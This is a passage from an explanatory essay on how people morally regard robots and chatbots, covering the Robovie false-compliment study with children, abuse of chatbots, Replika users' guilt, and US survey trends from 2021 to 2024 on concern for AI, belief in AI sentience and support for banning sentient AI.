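The Robovie study is unusual because it asked children for their reasons. Robovie complimented the children on their "orange" shoes, though the shoes were a different colour, and 58% of the children didn't correct it. Of these, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward, 18% thought that Robovie had seen the colour wrongly, and 8% saw no point in correcting it. One child had just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him". The 37% includes both children like this one, who was sparing the robot's feelings, and children who found the moment awkward and may have been sparing their own.

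People also insult chatbots. Ladak and colleagues cite *I Hate You!*, a 2008 paper by De Angeli and Brahnam on disinhibition, a loosening of usual restraint, with virtual partners. Ladak and colleagues suggest that making chatbots more humanlike could reduce abuse by increasing moral concern, but they also cite evidence that more humanlike machines receive more abuse. Both could happen if humanlike replies make most people kinder but give a few the reaction they want, as they seem to have done for some of the children who attacked a robot in Osaka.

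The clearest reports of guilt toward a machine come from users of Replika, a companion chatbot. In a study that Ladak and colleagues describe, some users felt guilty about causing their Replika's "death" by deleting the app, and others about being unable to give it enough emotional support. This guilt has no obvious human victim, unlike the guilt people expect to feel about keeping a store's money. The users seem to have felt it toward the chatbot, or at least toward a character they had come to know. But people who grow attached to a companion app are not typical, so the study can't show how common such guilt is among people who use chatbots for work or homework.

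### Has concern risen as AI has improved?

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI and the tendency to see a mind in it both rose significantly between surveys in 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the increases may reflect people's experience of talking to a more capable machine. They may also reflect news about AI, which reached people who had never used it.

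Belief in sentient AI didn't clearly continue to grow between 2023 and the end of 2024, even though chatbots improved a great deal. About 19% of Americans thought some AI was already sentient in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), compared with 17% at the end of 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that many Americans had little direct contact with these systems. In the 2024 national sample, only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences on the survey's list, which included talking about AI with friends or family. So many respondents were judging machines they knew only from the news or films. Pauketat writes that the institute ran the survey again in 2025, and people who talk to a chatbot every day may answer differently.

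It isn't clear whether exposure to AI raises or lowers moral concern for it. Within the 2024 samples, people with more exposure tended to show more concern. Yet the Prolific participants, 64% of whom had talked to a robot or AI, showed less concern than the national sample. They were also less likely to think sentient AI exists (11% against 17%) but more likely to think it is possible (41% against 35%). Perhaps using a chatbot makes its limits more obvious while making a future machine with feelings easier to imagine.

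Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also risen, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. This could reflect growing moral concern for AI, because people who think a machine might suffer have a reason not to build one. But people may have become more afraid of AI over the same period, and we can't distinguish fear from moral concern using only their answers about a ban.
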